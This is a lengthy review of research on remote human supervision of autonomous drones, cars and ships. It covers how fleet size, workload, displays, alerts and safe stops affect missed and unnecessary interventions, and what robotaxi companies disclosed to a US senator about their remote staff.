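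Participants missed more requests as the number of cars rose, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw paths for four cars. The number of inputs required explains much of this. Without zooming out, a participant needed at least three inputs per car when choosing suggested paths, seven when placing points and ten when drawing. For four cars, that means an input every 10, 4.3 or 3 seconds, respectively. The time cars stood waiting unattended followed the same pattern.

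Four cars give people more chances to miss a request than fewer cars do, so the number of missed requests would rise somewhat even if people missed the same share. But that can't explain why the rise depended so much on the method of control. A company's measurement of how many cars an assistant can handle therefore applies only to the method of control it tested, and the company should measure again if that method changes.

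People also guided the cars less accurately when they had more than one to help, though accuracy didn't worsen with every extra car. The average distance from the middle of the lane was 17 per cent greater with two requests than with one, 34 per cent greater with three and 25 per cent greater with four.

As with the drone pilots, every request was genuine, so participants never had to decide whether a car needed help. This means d′ and c have no meaning here. The results are relevant to a robotaxi service during an event such as a power cut, when many cars need help at once. On an ordinary day requests arrive separately, and an assistant could handle more than four cars.

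### Losing sight of the other ships

The pilots and the car assistants at least knew which vehicles wanted them. A shore operator may have to find out for herself.

Veitch and colleagues tested 32 people in a ship simulator. Each participant supervised either one vessel or three, and had either 20 or 60 seconds to act. Everyone first dealt with a handover and then with a takeover, in which they had to notice the problem themselves. Participants performed worse with three vessels than with one, and worse with 20 seconds than with 60.

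The experiment varied five factors at once, each with two settings: the number of vessels, the time available, the length of the quiet period beforehand, the participants' background, and whether they had decision support. That makes 32 combinations for 32 people. The design is efficient for estimating average effects, because each comparison can use about 16 people on either side. It is much weaker at showing how the factors affect each other. For example, a control centre would want to know whether three vessels cause trouble only when time is short, but only about eight people experienced each pairing of vessel number and time available.

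Both events also required an intervention, so someone who took control with little reason would have done well. The lower performance with three vessels could reflect delay, inattention or reluctance. The fixed order also complicates comparisons between handovers and takeovers, because participants had just seen one emergency before the takeover and were probably expecting another.

In a related Norwegian project, Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023) found that operators had a higher workload when supervising three ships than one (*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*). This fits the lower performance, but higher workload doesn't by itself mean more errors.

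*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) reports a master's project at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Thirteen men with navigation experience each supervised one, three or six simulated vessels through four half-hour runs. The first run had no planned incident. The others contained a head-on meeting with a crewed ship, a sudden conflict that left little time to act, and a technical failure signalled only by a red light on a side screen. There were no audible alarms.

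| | 1 ship | 3 ships | 6 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Average reaction time | 37 s | 25 s | 52 s |
| Closest distance, head-on meeting (nautical miles) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Closest distance, sudden conflict | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Closest distance, technical failure | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Workload rating (higher is harder) | 1.80 | 2.58 | 2.66 |

Only the workload ratings differed reliably between groups, specifically between one ship and six. The reaction times came from eye-tracking recordings of four people per group. The 15-second difference in reaction time between one ship and six has a standard error of about 20 seconds, so it could easily be due to chance, as could the good results with three ships.

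Arholm's observations of participants' behaviour are more informative than these averages. Everyone who supervised more than one ship concentrated too much on one of them for part of the experiment. The others sailed on unwatched, and many ran aground or collided, especially in the run with the sudden conflict. In these missed interventions the operator made no judgement at all, so training people to judge encounters better would not prevent them.

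Supervising several ships also made possible an error that can't happen with one ship. When a participant selected a ship, some of the screens switched to it but the control window did not. Some participants then took control of the wrong vessel, which caused at least one grounding. This error should count as an unnecessary intervention on the ship they steered and, if another ship needed help, a missed intervention on that one.

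Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023), in *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, recorded how attention narrows during a conflict. Eight experienced navigators, half of them now working in vessel traffic services, watched a 12-minute recording of three unmanned cargo ships crossing the Oslo fjord. For almost two and a half minutes, one of the ships was in a developing conflict with a leisure craft. Five of the six navigators with usable eye-tracking data kept their gaze close to those two vessels.

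Concentrating on the vessel in danger is reasonable unless it lasts too long. In this scenario it could have had serious consequences, because less than a minute after the conflict ended, another of the three ships failed to slow down and hit the dock at ten knots. But the participants were watching a recording, so they could only say what they would have done. Nobody watched a single ship for comparison, so the experiment shows how attention narrows but not how much worse this gets as ships are added.

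None of this supports MUNIN's figure of six ships per operator. According to Arholm, the project's report did not explain how it arrived at six or tested that number, and it described the results as inconclusive. When Arholm asked participants how many ships one person could safely supervise, their answers ranged from two to more than ten.

### Interventions that nobody needed

In the head-on meeting, Arholm had told the participants that their ship would act by itself to keep a nautical mile from other vessels. Only two of the 13 waited long enough for it to act. The rest took manual control first, mainly because nothing on the screens showed whether the ship had detected the other vessel or what it was going to do.

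Most of these takeovers were probably unnecessary, although nobody reran the encounter without them to check. They suggest that participants were very ready to intervene. Arholm does not say which groups the two participants who waited belonged to, but because there were only two, at least half of every group must have intervened early. Above that minimum, readiness to intervene could still have risen or fallen considerably with the number of ships.

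Twice in the run without an incident, a participant with six ships needlessly took manual control of one to slow it down, went to check on the others, and came back to find it aground. An operator with one ship might also have slowed it needlessly, but would probably have stayed to watch it. So even if operators with more ships make no more unnecessary interventions per ship, each one may do more harm. The earlier calculation of the best cut-off counted the danger to the other ships while the operator is busy. The ship she has just taken over can also be in danger, which is another reason for an operator with a large fleet to hold back, or at least to return control to the software before looking away.

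Arholm's performance measure would not have detected this problem in the encounters. A greater closest distance counted as safer sailing, so a participant who steered away early and needlessly could score better than one who correctly left the ship alone. Studies that measure performance only by closest distance reward unnecessary interventions.

Jiang and colleagues judged interventions more directly in their experiment with a robot exploring tunnels. They simulated what the robot did after each intervention and compared the area it covered with the area it covered when left alone. Experienced operators generally improved on the robot's own performance, while some novices made it worse. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without human help. The experiment used only one robot, but the same method would work with six and would show whether people's interventions become less useful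 as they have less time to think about each one.

None of these experiments reports both a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each number of vehicles, and no other study seems to either. Arholm's, with 13 participants, comes closest. The gap is not surprising, given how few papers in the ASSURE review measured even collisions. Without both rates, nobody knows whether operators with more ships become more reluctant to step in, as the earlier calculation implies they should, or by how much.

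### A mixed fleet is harder to count

Two fleets of six may not be equally demanding to supervise if their vehicles differ. Wang and colleagues compared hazard monitoring for a self-driving car and a drone. Participants watched one of them through its cameras while up to three other vehicles approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, which takes a little over three seconds. Hazards could come from eight positions at ground level around the car and from 14 positions at three heights around the drone.

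Participants reported a heavier workload and poorer awareness with the drone. They found the situation more demanding and understood it less well, but didn't report giving it less attention. So it would be risky to assume that an operator who manages six cars can manage three cars and three drones.

The study doesn't show how much less an operator could manage, because participants watched one vehicle at a time and rated their awareness without deciding whether to intervene. Scheduling also partly determined whether participants saw the car or the drone first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison.

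### Long quiet watches

An operator with few vehicles, or very capable ones, has too little to do. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare events *vigilance*. In a 1950 experiment, which Arholm describes, Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand and report when it skipped a second. After about half an hour, they began to miss many more of the skips.

The result was milder in the ship simulator. Veitch and colleagues had participants watch passively for either 5 or 30 minutes before the first event. The longer wait affected how bored they were but had only minor effects on performance. Mackworth's observers began to fail after about half an hour, so a longer wait might have impaired performance more. The study had about 16 people in each group, which gave it an 80 per cent chance of detecting a large difference of about one standard deviation, but it could have missed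 a moderate one.

In a longer simulation, lasting two hours, 131 psychology students each supervised four drones that flew their routes automatically. They had to respond to something about twice a minute. In the harder of two main tasks, they had 20 seconds to check whether the software had correctly distinguished enemy tanks from very similar friendly ones. The software was right 87 per cent of the time for some students and 60 per cent for the others.

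With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task held up fairly well for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest, it was about two standard deviations below its starting level. With the more reliable software, the worst drop was about half as large. Accuracy on the easier task, counting symbols, was uneven but showed no lasting decline. After the first 45 minutes, students also let more images expire without opening them.

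The late recovery suggests that the students were not simply exhausted. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and probably made a final effort. A shore operator who knows when her relief is due might do the same, which would make the middle of her watch the riskiest part.

As tired students continued the tank task, they accepted the software's recommendations less often, even when it was usually right. Perhaps weighing up its advice had become one more chore. In a control centre, fatigue could therefore cause unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones, if operators start overruling a machine that doesn't need help.

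The images that expired unopened were clearly failures of attention. The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either the students' ability to tell the tanks apart or their readiness to authorise a strike. Everyone had four drones, so the experiment shows the effects of time and unreliable software but not whether a fifth drone would have helped or harmed performance.

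*Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) describes an MIT experiment with an even lighter workload. Participants oversaw a team of unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. An automated planner did most of the work, to induce the kind of boredom that crews experience on real drone missions of 8 to 12 hours.

The participants were distracted for most of the mission, and their attention declined from hour to hour. Even so, they did better at some parts of the mission and worse at others than people in an earlier experiment with a moderate workload. Those who paid more attention generally performed better, particularly at tracking. Some of the best performers stayed extremely focused, while others kept themselves engaged by switching between the mission and other things.

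Participants also tended towards a similar level of activity however little the mission required, and that level was well above what was necessary. Busier participants were better at finding and destroying targets, but they hindered the automation's tracking. This is probably the best hint that boredom can cause unnecessary interventions, since an operator with nothing to do may start adjusting a plan that was working. It is only a hint because Hart measured how busy people were and how well the mission went, but did not judge whether each action was needed.

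An operator who seems alert can still miss problems. Arholm cites a 2018 maritime study by Pazouki and others with 12 participants, in which all but one of those without special training failed to notice an automation failure that triggered no alarm. People who have watched a system work well have little reason to keep checking it, and they can stop long before they get bored.

### Do errors rise at both ends of the workload range?

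Textbooks often plot performance against workload as an upside-down U. People perform poorly when they have too little or too much to do, and best somewhere in between. The curve is a version of the Yerkes–Dodson law, which relates performance to arousal. If the pattern holds for supervising vehicles, a centre could give an operator too few ships as well as too many.

There is good evidence that operators perform worse as vehicles are added, at least in delays and missed requests. People responded later when two drones needed attention, missed more requests with four cars than with one, and performed worse with three ships than with one.

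It is less certain that performance suffers when workload is low, as the curve predicts. Drone operators who rated their workload as fairly light became less accurate on a difficult visual task, but the decline came with time, and the experiment had no busier group for comparison. Hart's participants were bored and distracted but did no worse overall. Operators can partly escape underload by inventing work, which is one reason a light schedule doesn't always lead to poor performance. It may instead lead to needless activity, which few experiments count.

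Arholm found that the average closest distance over the three incidents was greatest with three ships, at 0.48 nautical miles, compared with 0.30 with one ship and 0.32 with six. But the differences were not statistically significant, each group had only four or five people, and one ship gave the best result in the sudden conflict, so these results are not enough to conclude that three ships are better than one.

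The experiments with cars and drones provide little evidence about very low workload, because even their easiest conditions were not quiet. A pilot with a single drone still faced six conflicts in 40 minutes. The ship simulator comes closest to a fair test, because some people watched one vessel passively before anything happened. Performance was worse with three ships than with one. If boredom with a single ship had been a serious problem, three ships might have kept people more alert and improved performance.

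There is no good evidence that giving a bored operator extra ships helps keep her alert, at least during half-hour watches. Eight-hour watches could be different, but testing this would require at least three levels of load, long watches at each level, and both cases that need intervention and cases that don't. Extra ships are also a risky way to relieve boredom because they add little work in a quiet hour but a great deal in the few minutes when two of them get into trouble.

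### Gamers and navigators

Veitch and colleagues compared trained navigators with people who play video games, whom companies might recruit instead if remote supervision mainly involves handling screens and switching quickly between tasks. Both groups had skills that transferred to the job, and neither did better overall. But the comparison was as small as the others in that experiment, so this is weak evidence that the groups are equally good.

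The experiment also included only emergencies that required action, so it can't show whether navigators are better at recognising an ordinary crossing that looks alarming, which is probably their greatest advantage. Kaarstad and colleagues found that some screen designs were particularly challenging for gamers, so the result of a comparison of navigators and gamers may also depend on how much the display leaves the operator to work out.

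Gaming experience may be a disadvantage on long, dull missions. Hart found that people with more gaming experience were worse at destroying hostile targets. They may be used to a faster pace and get bored sooner, but the experiment did not establish the reason.

Arholm cites a 1994 experiment by Riley in which pilots were more inclined than students to over-rely on automation, even though the task had nothing to do with flying. A centre that hires experienced officers should therefore still test whether they notice when the software is wrong. Until a study compares gamers and navigators on both kinds of error, the safest reason to prefer navigators is that they know the collision rules and normal traffic, which the job requires however many ships an operator supervises.

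### The results side by side

In this table, a dash means that the experiment provides no evidence on that point.

| Study | Load | Missed interventions | Unnecessary interventions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues | 1 or 3 ships; 5 or 30 quiet minutes | Performance worse with 3 ships, little changed by the longer wait | – | Performance worse with 20 s to act than with 60 s |
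| Kaarstad and colleagues | 1 or 3 ships | – (workload higher with 3) | – | – |
| Arholm | 1, 3 or 6 ships | Unwatched ships collided or ran aground; no reliable difference in closest distance | 11 of 13 people took over early in one encounter, not broken down by fleet size | 37, 25 and 52 s to react, not reliably different |
| Høstmark and colleagues | 3 ships | – (gaze narrowed to one conflict) | – | – |
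| Colley and colleagues | 1 to 4 requests at once | More missed, especially when drawing paths | – | Cars waited longer for attention |
| Monk and colleagues | 1, 3 or 5 drones | Safe separation mostly kept | – | 12.1, 15.0 and 15.2 s to respond; 29.9 s for a conflict that had to wait its turn |
| Two-hour simulation with 131 students | 4 drones | More images left unopened after 45 minutes | – (accuracy on the harder task fell, but combines both errors) | – |
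| Hart | Several vehicles, very little to do | No consistent increase | Busier operators hindered automatic tracking | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 car or 1 drone | – (awareness poorer with the drone) | – | – |

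## Changes that reduce both errors at once

Whoever sets a threshold has to choose which error to have more of. Better evidence, more time and fewer doubtful cases can reduce both.

In the earlier example, where a miss was 50 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention, an operator with a d′ of 2 missed 2.6 interventions and made 89 unnecessary ones per 1,000 cases at her best cut-off. If a better display raised her d′ to 2.5, the best cut-off would reduce these to 1.6 and 63. Halving the number of doubtful cases would not change her error rates, but it would halve the number of errors of each kind and give her more time for the remaining cases.

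### Showing what the ship has detected and plans to do

Researchers use the term *transparency* for showing what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A transparent display might have prevented many of the early takeovers in Arholm's ship experiment.

A design for such a display comes from van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. It adds information to a radar screen in three layers:

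- The decision layer shows the ship's planned track for the next three steps of six minutes each, its next change of course or speed, and whether it intends to give way.
- The analysis layer marks the vessels that the software considers important, with the one on a collision course in red, and shows where the ship has room to manoeuvre.
- The sensor layer adds every vessel the ship has detected, its type, and the state of the sensors.

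A supervisor probably wants to know first whether the ship can avoid the collision, and then how it reached its plan. The software works in the opposite order, from sensor data to decision.

Each layer helps the operator catch a different mistake. She can spot a bad manoeuvre from the first layer and a wrongly dismissed vessel from the second. The third helps her spot a vessel that the ship never detected, if she can compare that layer with another source, such as a camera image. The officers in the Norwegian bridge simulator had little more than the first layer.

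Van de Merwe's team built the display for an experiment they had not yet run. They prepared 70 traffic situations, 12 of them with no collision risk, so the same material could be used to count both unnecessary and missed interventions. They cite earlier reviews that found promising effects of transparency on awareness and performance. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 review, also led by van de Merwe, as evidence that well-designed displays improve awareness without adding workload. Neither paper gives figures for decision time or for the two errors.

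The simulator experiment by Veitch and colleagues comes closest to a direct test on ships. People performed better with a decision-support system than without one. Both emergencies in the experiment required action, so the result is good evidence that decision support helps people handle emergencies, but not that it helps them avoid unnecessary interventions.

### When more information does harm

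Extra information takes time to read. In the earlier example, one operator with 10 vehicles took 60 seconds per alert and was too late for 30 per cent of the cases that needed help. If a richer display raised her time to 75 seconds, she would be too late for 37 per cent. Suppose she had judged 80 per cent of the needed cases correctly when she reached them in time. With the new display, she would have to judge 89 per cent correctly to avoid missing more cases overall. A display that cut her time to 45 seconds would reduce the share she reached too late from 30 to 23 per cent.

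Van de Merwe and colleagues expect that showing all three layers at once would overload people. The display could instead show the decision first and let the operator open the rest. Porathe's *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* sketches another option, a separate display for urgent moments. It opens automatically when an alarm sounds and shows only what the operator needs for a decision about the next one to ten minutes. The software handles anything faster. In Porathe's example, a solid green line with a certainty score of 98 marks the course the ship has chosen. Dashed green lines mark other courses that the collision rules allow, and yellow and red lines mark courses that break them.

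The weakness is that the display relies on software to select the relevant information. If the software misdiagnoses the problem, the operator gets the wrong information and loses time. If it fails to detect a problem, the display never opens. Porathe acknowledged both risks and had not tried the design on users.

A persuasive display may also lead operators to accept bad plans. Suppose one proposed manoeuvre in ten is bad, and an operator rejects 84 per cent of the bad ones and accepts 84 per cent of the good ones. Her accuracy is 84 per cent. With a new, reassuring display, she rejects only 69 per cent of the bad ones but accepts 93 per cent of the good ones. Her accuracy rises to 91 per cent, but she lets through almost twice as many bad plans. Her d′ is still 2, so she is no better at telling good plans from bad.

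A trial of a new display therefore needs to include both good plans and bad ones, some of which the software presents with high certainty. Zhang and colleagues propose a display that also estimates the operator's state and adjusts what it explains and when. Such a display would need to measure workload reliably from moment to moment, which sensors do not yet do well.

### Signals the operator can feel or hear

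An operator studying one ship can't see a warning on another ship's screen, but she can hear or feel one. Such a signal gets her to look in time, though it doesn't improve her judgement of a case.

The gain can still be large. The operator in the earlier example who looked at only 70 per cent of cases in time had a hit rate of 59 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 11 per cent. If a signal got her to look at every case in time, she could raise her hit rate to 78 per cent without raising her false-alarm rate.

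Wang's team tested a vest with 40 small motors that showed the direction of an approaching vehicle by where they buzzed. For the drone, average awareness scores were 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, with or without screens. Only the vest and screens together reliably improved people's ratings of how well they understood the situation.

Oddly, people whose screens were blank rated themselves more aware than people who could see. They knew where each hazard was coming from, but they could not have judged whether it would pass safely. The published results do not include how many hazards people located correctly, and the vest never gave a false signal. The vest seems a promising way to direct attention, but nobody has shown that it reduces false alarms or missed interventions.

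In *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008) compared two styles of touch signal for drone operators. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones while listening for a code word on the radio. A wristband buzzed when a drone drifted off course, and an inflatable vest squeezed the operator when a drone was going to reach a target late. In one session, the signals were continuous, and the wristband buzzed harder and more often as the drift grew. In the other, each problem set off a single short signal.

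People corrected drift about 2.5 seconds sooner with the continuous signal than with the single one. Some of that difference may have come from earlier warning, because the continuous buzz began at small deviations and the single buzz only at ten degrees. For late arrivals, people responded about 1.7 seconds sooner with the single squeeze, though the researchers had to leave out five very slow responses, some of which they traced to trouble with the vest.

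Participants missed only one event, so the experiment could not show whether either style prevents misses. It also had no session without touch signals. Most participants preferred the single buzz, although they were slower with it, and Donmez and colleagues worry that people might eventually stop using a signal they find annoying. Some participants waited for a signal before checking the screen, which is risky if the software can miss a problem.

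One sound can also drown out another. In an earlier study by two of the same researchers, a continuous sound for drift led to faster corrections than separate beeps. But when they combined it with beeps for late arrivals, people responded to late arrivals more slowly than with any other combination, possibly because they didn't hear the beeps. The problem would be worse with six ships each making a continuous sound. Wang's team found a similar problem with touch. In pilot tests, sweeping vibrations worked for one hazard but confused people when there were several, so the researchers switched to a short buzz at one spot for each hazard.

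For a fleet, it is probably best to reserve touch or sound for the few alerts that can't wait, and to make the signal identify the vehicle.

### Earlier notice

Alerting the operator sooner gives her more time, but the software then has to predict further ahead and will be wrong more often. The mathematics is easy to see in Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, which models remote supervisors who take control of self-driving cars as they join a motorway. The software calls a supervisor whenever the merging car and a vehicle already on the motorway could both reach the merge point within a time *t*. The furthest a vehicle can travel in that time is

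distance = *vt* + ½*at*²

where *v* is its speed and *a* its greatest acceleration. At 30 metres per second with an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, a vehicle can cover about 163 metres in five seconds and 272 metres in eight. In light traffic, extending the notice from five seconds to eight therefore makes it about two-thirds more likely that some vehicle is close enough to trigger a call. Most of the extra calls will be needless, since a vehicle that could reach the merge point often won't.

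Whether earlier alerts are worthwhile depends on how much less accurate they make the software's predictions. This table shows the 10-vehicle example if earlier alerts give the operator two minutes to start instead of one.

| Notice | Software's d′ | Needed cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2.0 | 30% |
| 2 minutes | 2.0 | 23% |
| 2 minutes | 1.7 | 29% |
| 2 minutes | 1.5 | 33% |

Doubling the notice is a clear gain if predictions stay as good, but a loss if d′ falls to 1.5. A centre can estimate how the extra notice affects d′ by running the software on recorded voyages or drives, using data that stops one minute and then two minutes before the deadline.

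The system can also warn the operator in two steps, with a quiet early warning followed by a firm alert if the danger remains. Wang's team cite a study of drivers taking over from automation in which two-stage warnings improved awareness and reduced stress compared with a single alert. The early warning does little harm if a busy operator can ignore it.

### Turning a missed answer into a delay

A safe stop reduces the harm of a missed answer, usually to a delay, and this changes how readily the operator should step in.

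In the earlier example, a miss is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. If the vehicle stops itself safely in nine out of ten missed cases, with a loss of 5 units each time, the average loss from a miss falls from 200 to 24.5 units, and the best c rises from −0.35 to 0.70.

| Per 1,000 cases | No safe stop | Safe stop in 9 of 10 missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interventions | 0.9 | 3.8 |
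| Missed interventions with no safe stop | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Unnecessary interventions | 256 | 44 |
| Total loss | 432 | 138 |

The operator misses more cases, but fewer of them are dangerous, and she interferes far less. Nine out of ten is optimistic, though, because a vehicle stops only if it detects that it needs help. A safe stop would not have helped with the school bus, because the car had a wrong answer rather than no answer. It also does not help a ship that has not detected the shoal it is heading for.

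Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous because the car becomes an obstacle to fast traffic. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, note that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state the vehicle could reach, and may still be unsafe. They consider a stop in a motorway lane usually unacceptable and a stop on the hard shoulder usually the best available. On urban and rural roads, stopping in the lane is less dangerous because the difference in speed is smaller and other drivers are more used to stopped cars.

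After the stop, the operator must decide whether to leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic, or move it to a better place to stop. Each option can go wrong. A damaged car might swerve into the next lane, the connection might fail partway, or a stopped car moving off might surprise other drivers. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for an emergency stop, from a software fault to flash ice, and the right choice depends on which one applies. EU rules require confirmation that the cause has gone before the car leaves, but neither these rules nor the main standards specify in detail how it should rejoin traffic or what to do if the cause remains.

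A safe stop postpones some of the operator's work and may make it harder. If many cars stop at once, as happened in San Francisco, they also block one another. Kröger and Brettin, who write about private cars, note that a fleet could run out of room on the hard shoulder.

One suggestion is that a car perhaps shouldn't drive automatically where an emergency stop would leave it in an unacceptable position. For a fleet, this could mean choosing routes with places to pull over, or designing the cars to drive a little further before stopping.

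The MUNIN project planned for a ship to stop if it lost contact with the shore. Porathe thinks this is not always wise. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 nautical miles, the ship could hold its course and wait for the connection to return. In a busy lane of the English Channel, it should check for ships coming up on its starboard quarter, leave the lane, and then stop or anchor while broadcasting a warning by radio. The right response depends on where the ship is, so someone has to plan it before the voyage.

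### Taking work off a busy operator

Operators also miss problems because a request from another vehicle has just appeared. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had 16 people supervise a simulated drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions. Participants identified targets from the drone, helped the robot whenever it stopped, answered radio messages, and pressed a key if a symbol on the map moved. They noticed 35 per cent of the movements while they worked on the drone's targets, but only 13 per cent of those that coincided with a flashing request from the robot.

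In a second experiment with 16 people, software took over identifying targets halfway through every mission under the fixed scheme. Under the adaptive scheme, it took over at that point only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the first four movements. The figures for movements and questions come from the second half of the mission.

| | No help | Fixed help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
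| Movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Taking one task away clearly helped people keep track of the rest. People without help scored 30 per cent on the yes-or-no questions, well below chance, which suggests that they left many unanswered.

The advantage of adaptive over fixed help is less convincing. The adaptive software switched on in 60 of 64 missions, so people got almost the same help at the same moment under both schemes, and something other than well-timed help may explain the difference. Parasuraman and colleagues also didn't report how often people pressed the key when nothing had moved, so part of the improvement could have come from people pressing it more readily.

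A control centre could not copy the trigger directly, because it depended on events that the researchers had planted. The number of waiting requests is a more practical signal. When it rises, software could take over routine position reports or delay non-urgent questions until the operator is free. Delaying questions spaces out the work without handing any decisions to the software.

It is riskier to let the software settle doubtful cases by itself when the operator is busy. The software may make the most mistakes in the same traffic that overloads her, and no one would then check them.

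### Vehicles that make room for one another

Cars can avoid some requests for operator help by communicating and cooperating with each other. In Hickert and colleagues' model, a car on the motorway that can communicate sends its planned path to the merging car. The merging car then doesn't have to allow for every place the other car might reach, so fewer merges trigger a request. A cooperative car also adjusts its speed to open a gap, which holds back the human drivers behind it.

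With 30 per cent of vehicles automated, a team of supervisors could have someone immediately available for 99.9999 per cent of the merges that needed one if the cars cooperated, but for just over 90 per cent if they did not. These figures measure only whether a supervisor is free, not whether the merge ends safely.

The difference is so large because a merging car can't wait in a queue. If *k* supervisors receive enough calls to keep *A* people busy on average, the share of calls that find nobody free is

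(*A*^*k*/*k*!) / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^*k*/*k*!)

With 45 supervisors and an *A* of 45, about 11 per cent of calls go unanswered. If cooperation halves the number of calls, the share falls to about 1 in 100,000. With fewer calls, supervisors also have fewer occasions to take over needlessly.

As more of the traffic becomes automated, supervisors' workload grows if the automated cars can't communicate, but if they cooperate, each supervisor can cover more vehicles because more cars can make room.

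These results come from calculations, not from tests with human supervisors or real traffic. The calculations assume a single free-flowing lane, calls that arrive independently, and cooperative cars that open a gap early enough for the drivers behind to react safely. Hickert's team leave the effect of the slowing on traffic to later work. In practice, cars from competing companies would also have to share their plans. Ships could do something similar, and Zhang's team propose, among other measures, standard messages about routes and intentions.

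### Choosing which measure to try

As in the workload test, a centre should first check whether operators looked at each case in time, then calculate d′ and c for the cases they did look at.

| What the test shows | Main fault | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Operators reach needed cases late because they are busy with others | Too many requests at once | Fewer or better-spaced requests, a shared pool of operators, a safe stop |
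| Operators are free but don't look | Trouble goes unnoticed | Touch or sound signals |
| They look in time, d′ is low, and an extra minute raises it | Too little time | Earlier notice, slowing the vehicle, a safe stop |
| They look in time, d′ is low, and an extra minute doesn't help | Poor evidence | Displays of what the vehicle has detected and plans, better sensors |
| d′ is good but c is far from its best value | Wrong readiness to act | New instructions, training or feedback |

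The third and fourth rows require a small experiment. The tester stops the simulator at the deadline, asks the operator for a decision, and then lets the operator study the same frozen picture for another minute before deciding again. If d′ rises from 1.2 to 2.0, the operator had the evidence but needed more time to use it. If it rises only to 1.3, the evidence is poor, and longer notice will help only if the picture becomes clearer.

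When more than one fault applies, it makes sense to deal with lateness first. A better display is of little use to an operator who opens it after the deadline, and if it takes longer to read, more of her answers will be late.

After each change, the centre should measure both errors again and recalculate the best thresholds. In the example above, operators who gained a safe stop but kept their old threshold would still make 256 unnecessary interventions per 1,000 cases, whereas the new best threshold would result in 44.

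## Checking a service that is already running

Operators in a simulator know they are being tested, and the researcher knows where the problems are. In a live service the problems are unplanned, and the company that runs the vehicles holds almost all the records of how its staff handled them.

### What seven companies disclosed

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how often remote staff get involved in driving, how long vehicles wait for them, and what happens when staff don't respond. All seven refused to say how often staff intervene, according to his office.

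The companies gave different reasons. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility answered that companies do not count sessions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Waymo called the figures trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering was progressing. It also argued that the number of requests is not material, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

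Waymo's point is reasonable, because a cautious car that often requests help may be safer than one that seldom does. But Waymo also withheld another figure the senator had requested, the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the car's plan. That figure would exclude requests that resolved on their own.

The companies were more forthcoming about other matters. A dash means that a company gave no figure or description.

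| Company | Remote staff | One-way delay | Shift | If no help comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | – | 12 hours | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| May Mobility | Michigan, "relatively small number" | 100–140 ms, 500 at worst | 6 h 55 min of active work | – |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – | Car stops; field staff may come |
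| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | – | Car brings itself to a safe state |
| Tesla | Texas, California | – | 7.5 hours of active work | – |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | 9 hours | Car drives on until it can pull over |
| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst | – | Car pulls over |

The delays in the table cover only the time a signal takes to travel. The senator had asked for the time until a human begins to deal with the request, which includes any wait in a queue. Only Waymo gave even a rough answer, saying that advice arrives on average in "a matter of seconds". The average can be that short even when some requests wait much longer. If 990 requests take 5 seconds each and 10 take ten minutes each, the average is about 11 seconds.

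An extra tenth of a second matters little when a stopped car already waits several seconds for an answer, though Markey's office emphasises this difference in delay between Waymo's American and overseas centres. The same delay would matter much more for remote driving, which Tesla allows at low speed.

Zoox describes the most useful practice in the letters. It monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are, and when they are too busy it adds staff, moves sessions to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service. No other company described reducing its fleet to match its staff's workload.

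None of the letters gives an error rate. Motional says it evaluates agents on measures such as successfully completed interactions and the time they take to connect and resolve a request. Waymo measures correctness and handling time. In 2025 it had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one site, examined training and daily operations, and confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice guide. The audit is evidence of sound procedures, but outsiders can't learn from it how often agents answer wrongly.

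### Why 43 cars per agent is not a workload

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The agents only answer requests, although Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes them as "overseeing" the fleet, which could suggest that each of them watches 43 cars.

The agents' workload depends on how many requests arrive and how long each one takes. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,380 an hour on average. The request rates and times below are invented, but all fit the published ratio.

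| Requests per ride | Agent's time per request | Share of time agents are busy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 s | 2% |
| 1 | 30 s | 28% |
| 3 | 30 s | 85% |

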